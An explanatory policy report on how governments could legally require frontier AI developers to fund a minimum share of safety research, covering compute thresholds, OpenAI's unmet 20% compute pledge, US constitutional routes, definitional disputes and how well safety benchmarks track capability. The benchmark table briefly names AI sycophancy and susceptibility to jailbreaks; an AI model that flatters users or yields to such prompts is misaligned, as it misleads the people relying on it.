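# How Governments Could Require AI Developers to Fund Safety Research: Legal Routes and Penalties

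## What a safety research floor is and what the law must supply

A safety research floor is a legal duty on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to devote at least a set share of their research money, staff or computing power to safety research. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, such as finding ways to supervise a system whose answers people cannot easily check, or testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Developers already do some of this work voluntarily, and at least one has publicly promised a fixed amount. A floor would make a minimum amount mandatory and penalize developers that fall short.

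Most AI safety law covers how developers manage and disclose risks rather than how much safety research they fund. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for advanced AI (US state bills, the European Union's code of practice, voluntary commitments) and lists four obligations common to all nine: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's risks, and take measures to reduce them. A developer can do all of this without meeting any research target, or put a fifth of its budget into safety research while publishing nothing and skipping risk assessments. State laws such as those of California and New York cover disclosure and reporting, but KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reports that state senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill that would require developers to devote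 a percentage of their resources to safety research.

The two kinds of duty overlap at one point, because a developer will want to count the cost of compulsory model tests towards its safety research floor. Whoever drafts the law can decide whether to allow this.

### Frontier models and FLOP

The companies in question build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. "Most capable" is hard to put in a statute, so legislators usually reach for a stand-in: the amount of arithmetic that went into training the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold, the amount above which legal duties apply, counts the total over the whole training run. (Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed and is a different thing.)

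A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its threshold at that figure, and several state bills have since used the same one.

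No known model had crossed the threshold at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that the first in its data to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may build several of these models, but a floor based on compute alone would probably still reach a growing number of firms, including some with little research money to take a share of.

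Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds financial thresholds in the policy framework behind its draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The bill would again require developers to test, publish and report. The law firm's summary mentions no required share of spending for safety research.

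### The one-third call and the 20% pledge

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how an AI laboratory divides its computing power. It compares the current proposals for minimum safety shares with two numbers from 2023, one from researchers and one from a company.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and a Nobel laureate (Insurance Journal, *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*). As evidence of neglect, they cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, though this does not show how much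 any developer was spending on it.

The research areas covered by the one-third share run from supervising AI systems and testing them for dangerous capabilities to reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. If a statute adopted the same list, a good deal of ordinary product work could count. Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to meet this share, but do not call for a law requiring it. They do want regulators to mandate incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for outside auditors, and they want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems.

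In July 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to this. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period. Tech Brew, summarising later reporting by the New Yorker, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety work in general, not to that team.

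If the pledge had been law, a court would have struggled to find a breach because, according to one of Kahn's sources, the team never had clear metrics for calculating the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, which comes to 80 unit-years, or 5% a year, which comes to 20. Kahn's source offered a third reading, 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth, under which OpenAI had arguably missed nothing yet when it dissolved the team. The phrase "to date" also fixes the base at July 2023. If a developer's computing power grows tenfold over four years, 20% of the old stock is 2% of the new.

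More recent proposals are closer to rules. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require frontier developers to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, starting at about 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. Outside auditors would check this from inside the companies. The group calls its proposals tentative and says it worked them out in under a week. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes waiting until automated AI research passes a set risk threshold and then using incentives to shift resources towards safety or towards wider use of existing models.

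### Why a promise gives nobody a claim

When a company breaks a public promise about its research budget, usually nobody can sue. US contract law generally requires an exchange, in which the other party gives or does something in return for the promise, and OpenAI's announcement involved no exchange. Courts do sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when a particular person reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A researcher who had left a good job to join the Superalignment team might have had the beginnings of such a case, but the likely remedy would have been money for the researcher rather than the promised computing time.

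The remaining option is for regulators to enforce research pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that its chairman has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC is currently interested in false claims about what AI products can do. To act on a research pledge, the agency would have to argue that the pledge misled consumers about something that mattered to them. A win would punish the statement but might not produce the research, and other companies could protect themselves by promising less or making vaguer promises.

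On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a vague one-page pledge called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None concerns research spending, so the accord would not be a safety research floor even if it were binding.

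The AI safety accord is binding only "morally", in Trump's phrase. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose security conditions on foreign investments. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and Martin holds the accord to the same standard in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The accord's central sentence is that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin observes that a government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only for a plan to hold regular meetings.

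The text closes with a firmer statement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as saying that their companies "are committed to doing this", but they do not specify to whom or by when. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The document also attaches no consequence to failure. The heads of other large technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

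Companies keep voluntary promises when doing so is profitable. They are less likely to keep a promise to fund safety research because, as Haykel argues in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, such research benefits the public without necessarily earning the developer anything, and the developer may believe that it slows products down.

### The parts of a binding floor

A floor that a court will enforce needs seven things. OpenAI's pledge had rough versions of two, a named company and a base.

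- A source of power. Congress can act under the US Constitution, an agency under a statute, and the European Union under its treaties. A US state can legislate too, subject to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.
- A covered developer, meaning a definition of who owes the duty. Training compute, revenue and research spending are the usual tests.
- A base, the total of which the floor is a percentage. It might be research spending, computing power or staff time, and the law has to fix the period over which to measure it.
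- A definition of qualifying research, the work that counts towards the floor. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, which gives developers plenty of room to relabel.
- A way to check. The public knows about OpenAI's 20% mainly because insiders talked to reporters. A law would need records that an outsider can inspect, and probably an independent verifier, an outside body that government licenses or registers to do the inspecting.
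- A sanction that costs more than the developer saves by ignoring the duty.
- A defence in court. A developer facing a bill of this size will sue, and the government will need answers on free speech, property rights and whether the rule was clear enough to follow.

The base is the easiest of these to underrate. Gan's reference laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its safety share is therefore 5% of all computing power but about 9% of research computing power. The AI Futures Project's 25% minimum for safety research comes with a 70% minimum for serving customers, which leaves 5% for everything else. Measured against research alone, the safety share is about 83%.

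The base also affects where the resources for safety research come from. If the floor is a share of all computing power, a developer can meet it by serving customers less and leave its capability research untouched. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the term "safety floor" only for this arrangement, in which the safety share comes out of customers' computing power. If the base is the research budget, serving customers less does not by itself raise the safety share, so the developer has to move money within the budget or find more.

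### The legal vehicles

Governments can impose the duty through several kinds of legal instrument. A statute applies it to every developer that meets the definition. A licence makes the floor a condition of permission to train or release a frontier model. A contract term binds only companies that choose to sell to the government. Similarly, a subsidy condition binds only developers that accept grants, tax relief or access to public infrastructure. An emergency order relies on powers that the legislature has already given the executive, such as those in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

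### Developer A

Developer A is an invented company that trains frontier models. Its figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any real developer.

| Developer A (invented), per year | Amount | Share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40bn | – |
| Research spending (the base) | $20bn | 100% |
| Floor | $2bn | 10% |
| Actual qualifying research | $0.8bn | 4% |
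| Shortfall | $1.2bn | 6% |

The shortfall is the floor minus what Developer A spent on qualifying research: 0.10 × $20bn − $0.8bn = $1.2bn, or 3% of revenue. If the legislature had adopted the one-third figure instead, the floor would be about $6.7bn and the shortfall about $5.9bn.

Developer A can reach 10% in four ways. It can move $1.2bn from other research into qualifying research, which leaves the base at $20bn. It can spend new money on qualifying research, but this also enlarges the base, so the amount it needs, x, must satisfy (0.8 + x) / (20 + x) = 0.10, which gives about $1.33bn. It can keep safety research at $0.8bn and cut other research until the total falls from $20bn to $8bn. No company would do that to satisfy a regulator, but a company cutting research for another reason would move closer to compliance without doing any more safety work. Finally, it can relabel $1.2bn of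 existing research as safety research, which would cost little beyond the paperwork.

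## Enacting the floor in a federal statute

A federal statute is the most direct way to make Developer A close its $1.2bn shortfall, because it applies whether or not the company wants a contract, a subsidy or a permit. Congress can legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution. The two that fit a safety research floor are the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce and the power to tax.

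### Commerce and compelled activity

The main doubt about the commerce power comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which required most Americans to have health insurance. Five justices concluded that the commerce power did not authorize this requirement, because Congress was ordering people who were not participating in the insurance market to enter it.

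A developer could make the weak argument that a floor has the same defect, since it orders a company doing one kind of research to take up another. Developer A already sells $40bn of AI services a year, and Congress routinely makes companies in a market do things they would rather not do, such as fitting seat belts or testing drugs. A company that trains a frontier model and sells nothing is a harder case, but the Court held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), which concerned home-grown marijuana, that Congress can regulate non-commercial activity if such activity, taken as a whole, substantially affects an interstate market.

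Drafters usually write the link to commerce into the definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main House bill on frontier AI safety, defines a frontier developer as "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP.

### Taxing the shortfall

The insurance requirement survived in *NFIB* because a different majority upheld the payment for going uninsured as a tax, although Congress had called it a penalty. The payment could never exceed the price of insurance, it applied whether or not the person meant to break the law, and the tax authority collected it without criminal sanctions. The Court contrasted it with the child labour tax it had struck down in 1922, which took 10% of a company's net income however small the violation, applied only to knowing violations, and relied partly on labour inspectors for enforcement.

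A tax of 60% on Developer A's shortfall would come to $720m and look much like the payment in *NFIB*, but the company would save $480m by paying it instead of funding the research. A tax of 150%, or $1.8bn, removes that saving but looks more like a punishment. The distinction between a tax and a punishment matters less if the commerce power supports the floor, as it probably does, because Congress can then impose an ordinary penalty.

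The tax code already contains a levy on a spending shortfall. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. If it falls short, it owes 30% of the missing amount, and then 100% if it still does not pay out. Foundations get favourable tax treatment in return, so the comparison with an AI company is imperfect. If Congress calls the charge on AI developers a tax, a developer will generally have to pay it before suing for a refund.

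### The medical loss ratio

The closest American precedent for a compulsory spending share is also in the ACA. Since 2011, health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85% of those from large employers, on claims and on improving the quality of care, or refund the difference. This share is called the medical loss ratio because insurers call the claims they pay "losses".

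The denominator is premiums minus taxes and regulatory fees. Suppose an insurer collects $1bn in premiums, pays $50m in taxes and fees, and spends $700m on claims and $20m on quality improvement. Its ratio is 720/950, or 75.8%. Reaching 80% would have taken $760m, so it owes its customers the $40m difference. Insurers average their figures over three years, and small plans get a statistical allowance because a few expensive patients can change their ratio a lot.

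Congress put the percentages, the outline of the formula and the refund in the statute. It left the detailed definitions to the state insurance regulators' association, subject to approval by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS could also lower the 80% figure in states where keeping it might destabilize the individual market, and did so for seven.

Most of the disputes have been about what counts toward the ratio. Insurance brokers lobbied to exclude their commissions from the premium total, which would have raised insurers' ratios, but HHS refused. HHS examiners later found insurers counting overheads such as marketing as quality improvement. Some were also paying doctors bonuses that raised the ratio to the minimum, so the money did not go to customers. HHS tightened the rules on both practices in 2022. It had earlier let insurers skip the accounting for quality improvement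 and claim a flat 0.8% of premiums, about the industry average, but a federal court set that option aside in 2021.

Insurers refunded about $1.1bn for the first year and about $2.5bn in 2020. It is less clear whether the rule made insurance cheaper. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) found that insurers below the minimum mostly reached it through higher claims costs, which rose by 7% in the individual market, while premiums did not change.

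A safety research floor would be harder to run than the one for insurers. Quality improvement, the category insurers can most easily stretch, is under 1% of premiums, and nearly everything else in the numerator is doctor and hospital bills. Under a safety research floor, every item in the numerator would depend on a judgement about what the research is for. Congress would also have to name a different recipient for the refund, such as a public research fund, because no customer of Developer A has overpaid for safety research.

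### Laws that compel safety studies

Congress has long made companies pay for research into the dangers of their own products. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue a "data call-in", a notice that a pesticide needs further studies to stay on the market. Manufacturers then have 90 days to show that they are arranging the studies, either alone or by sharing the cost of a joint study. If a company does not, the EPA can suspend its registration for that pesticide.

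The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA order tests on a chemical that may present an unreasonable risk, if existing information is insufficient and testing is necessary to fill the gap. The Food and Drug Administration can require studies of a drug after approval when there are signs of a serious risk, but only after finding that its ordinary monitoring would not be enough.

In each case the agency identifies a product, a question and a gap in the evidence, and courts can review whether these justify the study. In *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024), a federal appeals court threw out an order for a bird reproduction study on an industrial solvent because the agency had not adequately supported the need for it. None of these laws requires a company to spend a set share of its research budget, so they are better precedents for compulsory safety research than for a percentage. A statute could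 combine the two by letting the agency require particular studies from frontier developers and counting the cost of those studies towards the floor.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

Congress could write "10%" into the statute and leave the agency only the paperwork. It might prefer to let an agency choose the number, because the right share could change quickly. How much it has to write down depends on four lines of case law, and two sample clauses show the difference. The first is short:

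> The Under Secretary shall issue regulations to ensure the safe development of frontier models.

The second borrows its officer and its base from the FRONTIER Act:

> (a) Each covered developer shall, in each fiscal year, spend on qualifying research at least the required percentage of its AI-related development expenditures.
>
> (b) The Under Secretary shall set the required percentage by regulation, at at least 5 and at most 15 percent, after considering the catastrophic risks that existing safeguards do not control, the qualifying research that covered developers already conduct, the supply of qualified researchers, and cost.
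>
> (c) "Qualifying research" means research whose primary purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, as the Under Secretary further defines by regulation.
>
> (d) Until a regulation under (b) takes effect, the required percentage is 5 percent.

If the agency used the "ensure safety" clause to impose a 10% floor, its biggest problem would be *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The EPA had power to set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction" and used it to push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Court has never set a dollar threshold for a major question, but a rule that directs $2bn a year of one company's research, based on a clause that does not mention research,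 would be an obvious target for such a challenge.

The agency could also lose even if the court did not apply that doctrine. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice. The dispute was similar to this one, because a fisheries agency had made herring boats pay up to a fifth of their returns for the government observers they carried, under a statute that did not mention such payments for herring boats. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves. "Safe development" most naturally covers testing and safeguards for a model that a company is building, but much safety research concerns models that do not exist yet.

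The range-and-criteria clause answers both objections because Congress itself imposes the floor. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term, as paragraph (c) does. Courts would still check that the definition stays within "primary purpose" and that the agency reached it through reasoned decision-making.

A developer might argue that Congress has given away its lawmaking power. The Constitution allows Congress to delegate if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld by six votes to three a scheme under which the Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies a percentage of certain revenues to fund services for poor and rural customers. The percentage was above a third at the time, and the statute set no numerical cap. The Court found it enough that the charge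 had to be "sufficient" for a purpose Congress had described. A 5% to 15% range with four criteria is much tighter, and confines Developer A's floor to between $1bn and $3bn. The Court also accepted that a private body helped calculate the charge, because the commission kept the final decision. A statute that lets independent verifiers or an industry group propose definitions of qualifying research should likewise leave the final decision to the agency.

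The remaining hurdle applies to the longer clause too. Courts set aside "arbitrary" rules, and since *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983), a case about airbags, they have expected an agency to examine the evidence and explain how it supports the agency's choice. The evidence for any particular share is thin. Published proposals range from about 5% to a third, and these figures are not derived from measured results. An agency that copied 10% from an open letter would probably lose in court. It would do better to survey what developers spend, estimate how many researchers they could hire, and explain why it chose 10% over 8%.

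This problem largely disappears if Congress picks the number, because courts do not demand that kind of explanation from a legislature. But changing the number then takes another act of Congress. Paragraph (d) is a compromise under which some duty applies from the start, even if litigation over the agency's figure lasts for years. For safety standards generally, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that Congress list the risks developers must address and let the regulator add to the list but never shorten it. If the research share could likewise only rise, it would need a ceiling to stay within the reasoning above.

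### What the federal bills contain

No leading federal bill contains a safety research floor, though the FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating the mechanisms for one. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. It developed from a 269-page draft that Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the most serious AI safety bill so far.

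The duties rise with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5bn in revenue and $10bn in spending, such as Developer A, would need a licensed independent verifier to assess it at least every six months. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office covers all nine sections and lists no required share for safety research.

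The bill defines a usable base for the floor. "AI-related development expenditures" covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. Spending on safety work is part of that total, as it is in Developer A's figures.

If the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security tried to add a floor by regulation, the rule would probably fail under *West Virginia*. The House of Representatives text requires that official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must "at a minimum" address nine listed subjects. A regulation could require each framework to commit a share of spending to safety research, and the commitment would be binding because developers must comply with their frameworks. But the nine subjects include risk thresholds, cybersecurity and incident response, not research budgets. Developers would also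 point to a provision that lets the Under Secretary raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds under stated criteria, with a review every two years and 180 days' notice. Congress would have expressly authorized changes to those numbers but not the setting of a research share. A rule requiring frameworks to disclose research spending would stand a better chance.

An independent verifier could recommend more safety research as a "corrective action". The developer would have to reply within 14 days and would face a penalty of up to $1m a day for ignoring the report. The bill sets no express penalty for replying but declining the recommendation, although the Under Secretary could write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory.

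Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, is a weaker starting point for a floor. According to Baker Botts, it requires regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, protects whistleblowers, and allows a model to be blocked only through a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in the newsletter thezvi, calls the rulemaking power "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. If he is right, Congress would have to write any floor into the AEGIS Act itself.

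Senate negotiators discussed a broader duty. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. The secretary might ask about safety staffing, but using "reasonable steps" to impose a 10% floor on the whole industry would meet the same objections as the "ensure safety" clause.

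### Prospects in the new Congress

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals is close to becoming law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Republican negotiator, told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

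Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and would displace only weaker state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills from other members that go further, by banning superintelligent AI or requiring shutdown controls, but it describes no frontier-safety bill with a research share.

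President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Ending a filibuster, which blocks a Senate vote, takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need only four Republicans. There is some Republican support. Cruz told the Associated Press, in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk next year. But the podcast host Rob Wiblin expects that a bill with enough support to override a veto might be too weak to be useful.

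He points instead to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, as a place to attach negotiated AI provisions. A tax on the shortfall could also go through the Senate's budget reconciliation procedure, which lets tax measures pass with a simple majority. Congress used it in 2017 to cut the ACA's payment for going uninsured to zero. The procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental, and opponents would argue that this rules out a tax designed to change how companies do research. The tax would still need the president's signature.

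## Defining what counts as safety research

Suppose Developer A spends $600m a year on product filters, the software that stops its chatbot from answering abusive or illegal requests. This spending counts towards its $20bn research budget but not towards its $0.8bn of qualifying research. If the company can reclassify the filter work as safety research, it can raise its qualifying research to $1.4bn, or from 4% to 7% of the budget, and halve its shortfall to $600m without doing any new research.

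Companies do relabel other spending as research to meet quotas. China taxes high-technology companies at a lower rate if they spend a minimum percentage of their sales on research and meet other conditions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research spending. Those companies had to pass off administrative costs as research. A frontier AI developer would only have to pass off other research as safety research, which is probably easier.

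### Four ways to write the definition

A definition by purpose counts work according to why the company did it. It covers research that nobody had thought of when Congress passed the law, and excludes capability research that happens to make models safer. But the developer writes the records of its own motives, so it could mislabel work. It could also do so without bad faith. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safetywashing* that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to get the safety label by default.

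The statute could instead list the activities that qualify. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), names eight areas that would earn a tax credit: governance, security, robustness, bias, alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. An auditor can check a project against a list more easily than against a motive. But a list admits anything that fits a heading, so "human-AI collaboration" could cover much of the work of designing a pleasant chatbot. It would also exclude any new field of safety research that didn't fit a heading until legislators amended the statute.

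Legislators could also consider who benefits from the research. ARI's proposal would partly do this by requiring companies to publish their findings, with redactions for security. This requirement excludes work that serves only the developer's own products. Without an exception, it also excludes findings that are too dangerous to publish. It still allows any capability research that the company is willing to publish, so publication works better as an extra condition than as the whole definition.

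Finally, an agency could rule on projects in advance. France lets companies ask whether a project qualifies for its research tax credit, and treats three months without a reply as approval. Under a rule like this, whatever the agency approves would count as safety research, but work that cannot wait for an answer would not. The agency would need staff who understand the research. Its ruling would protect only the project the company described, so someone would still have to check that the company's actual work matched the description.

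A workable statute would probably combine a list that the agency can update, a purpose test for each project, and advance rulings for the largest projects. If Developer A needed a ruling for every project of $50m or more, meeting its $2bn floor would require at most 40 rulings.

### How tax law and statisticians define research

Section 41 of the US tax code gives companies a credit for research spending, and they have argued with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about its limits since 1981. Under IRS guidance, an activity must pass four tests:

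- The cost must be one that tax law treats as a research expense.
- The work must aim to discover technological information, which means resolving an uncertainty by means of engineering, computer science or natural science.
- The company must intend to use the result in a new or improved "business component", such as a product, process or piece of software.
- Substantially all of the activities must form part of a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies an uncertainty and evaluates ways to resolve it.

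The Treasury regulation *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), excludes routine quality testing, debugging and most work on a product that is ready for sale. Research can qualify even if it does not succeed.

The experimentation test would be useful in a safety research floor because it would exclude the daily running of product filters, which does not involve evaluating ways to resolve an uncertainty. The business component test would be harmful because it might exclude research on supervising models that do not exist yet, but would include work on improving a product filter.

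The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that statistical offices use to measure research and development (R&D), counts work as R&D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The work need not be tied to a product, and basic research with no application in view qualifies.

Frascati is stricter about novelty, because it compares a company's findings with what the industry already uses and excludes copying. In January 2001, the Treasury issued a similar "discovery test", which required research to advance knowledge in its field. Tax Notes' *IRS Issues Proposed Research Credit Regs* (2001) records that the Treasury proposed dropping the test the same year. A company can now earn the credit for working out something that its competitors already know. The looser rule suits a floor better, because developers keep some safety methods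 secret, and a rival that has to rediscover one is still doing safety research.

### Work with more than one purpose

Section 41 has a procedure for mixed projects. The company first tests the whole product. If at least 80% of the research activities are experimentation, the rest can usually count too. If not, the company applies the tests to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts, until one passes. The regulation calls this "shrinking back". A shortcut applies to software that serves both the company's own administration and outside users. If outside use makes up at least 10% of total use, the company can count 25% of the research costs that would otherwise qualify.

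The OECD tells statisticians to count borderline work as research and development in full, in part or not at all, often according to its primary purpose. If a prototype, such as the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, is also put to ordinary use, they should count only the additional cost of the experimental part.

If Developer A spends $120m of its $600m filter budget on experiments with new ways to detect requests for help with weapons, and the rest on tuning the filters for ordinary commercial use, the rule for mixed work determines how much of the budget counts as safety research.

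| Rule for mixed work | Amount that counts | Developer A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, if safety is one of the purposes | $600m | 7% |
| Whole project, if 80% is safety research | $0 | 4% |
| The 80% rule with shrinking back | $120m | 4.6% |
| A flat 25% | $150m | 4.75% |

An 80% rule also encourages developers to bundle commercial work with safety research. Developer A could combine the $120m of experiments with $30m of commercial tuning into one project. Exactly 80% of that project would be safety research, so the whole $150m could count.

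Courts have been strict about costs that a company would have had anyway. In *Union Carbide v. Commissioner* (2012), a chemical company tested new methods on its production lines and claimed the cost of the raw materials as research. A federal appeals court refused to count materials the company would have used anyway to make goods for sale. Without a similar rule, Developer A could run one safety experiment during a $1bn training run and claim the whole run as safety research.

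Companies also lose research tax credits because they lack records. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a shipbuilder lost its credit, even though it had designed new vessels, because it could not show what fraction of its employees' activities was experimentation. A covered developer would need to log staff time and computing jobs by project from the start.

British experience suggests that large companies make fewer bad claims. The UK tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for about 24% of the cost of research tax relief for small companies in 2020–21, but under 4% in the scheme that large companies mostly use. Nearly all covered developers would be large, but they would be applying a new legal category, safety research, without decades of rulings on what it covers.

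### What safety benchmarks measure

Congress could try to avoid arguments about purpose by measuring results, so that research would qualify if it raised a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks. Ren and colleagues checked whether such scores reflect safety or just general ability. They took 26 chat models and combined each model's results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as maths and medical questions, into one capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models' results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

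| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions on long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
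| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the top four rows look like additional capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. If a statute relied on those benchmarks, a developer could train a larger model and claim the training run as safety research because its "safety" scores rose.

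Writing "uncorrelated with capability" into the definition would be just as risky. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their study, objected that the correlations describe past models rather than the benchmarks themselves. Newer models may be safer because developers did more safety work on them, and anyone can lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

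Newer results support this worry. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for AI agents, run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation with general-knowledge test scores of 0.71 under one scoring method and 0.16 under another. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

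A worse safety score can also be justified. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which evaluators may judge less safe than the much older GPT-2 because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot.

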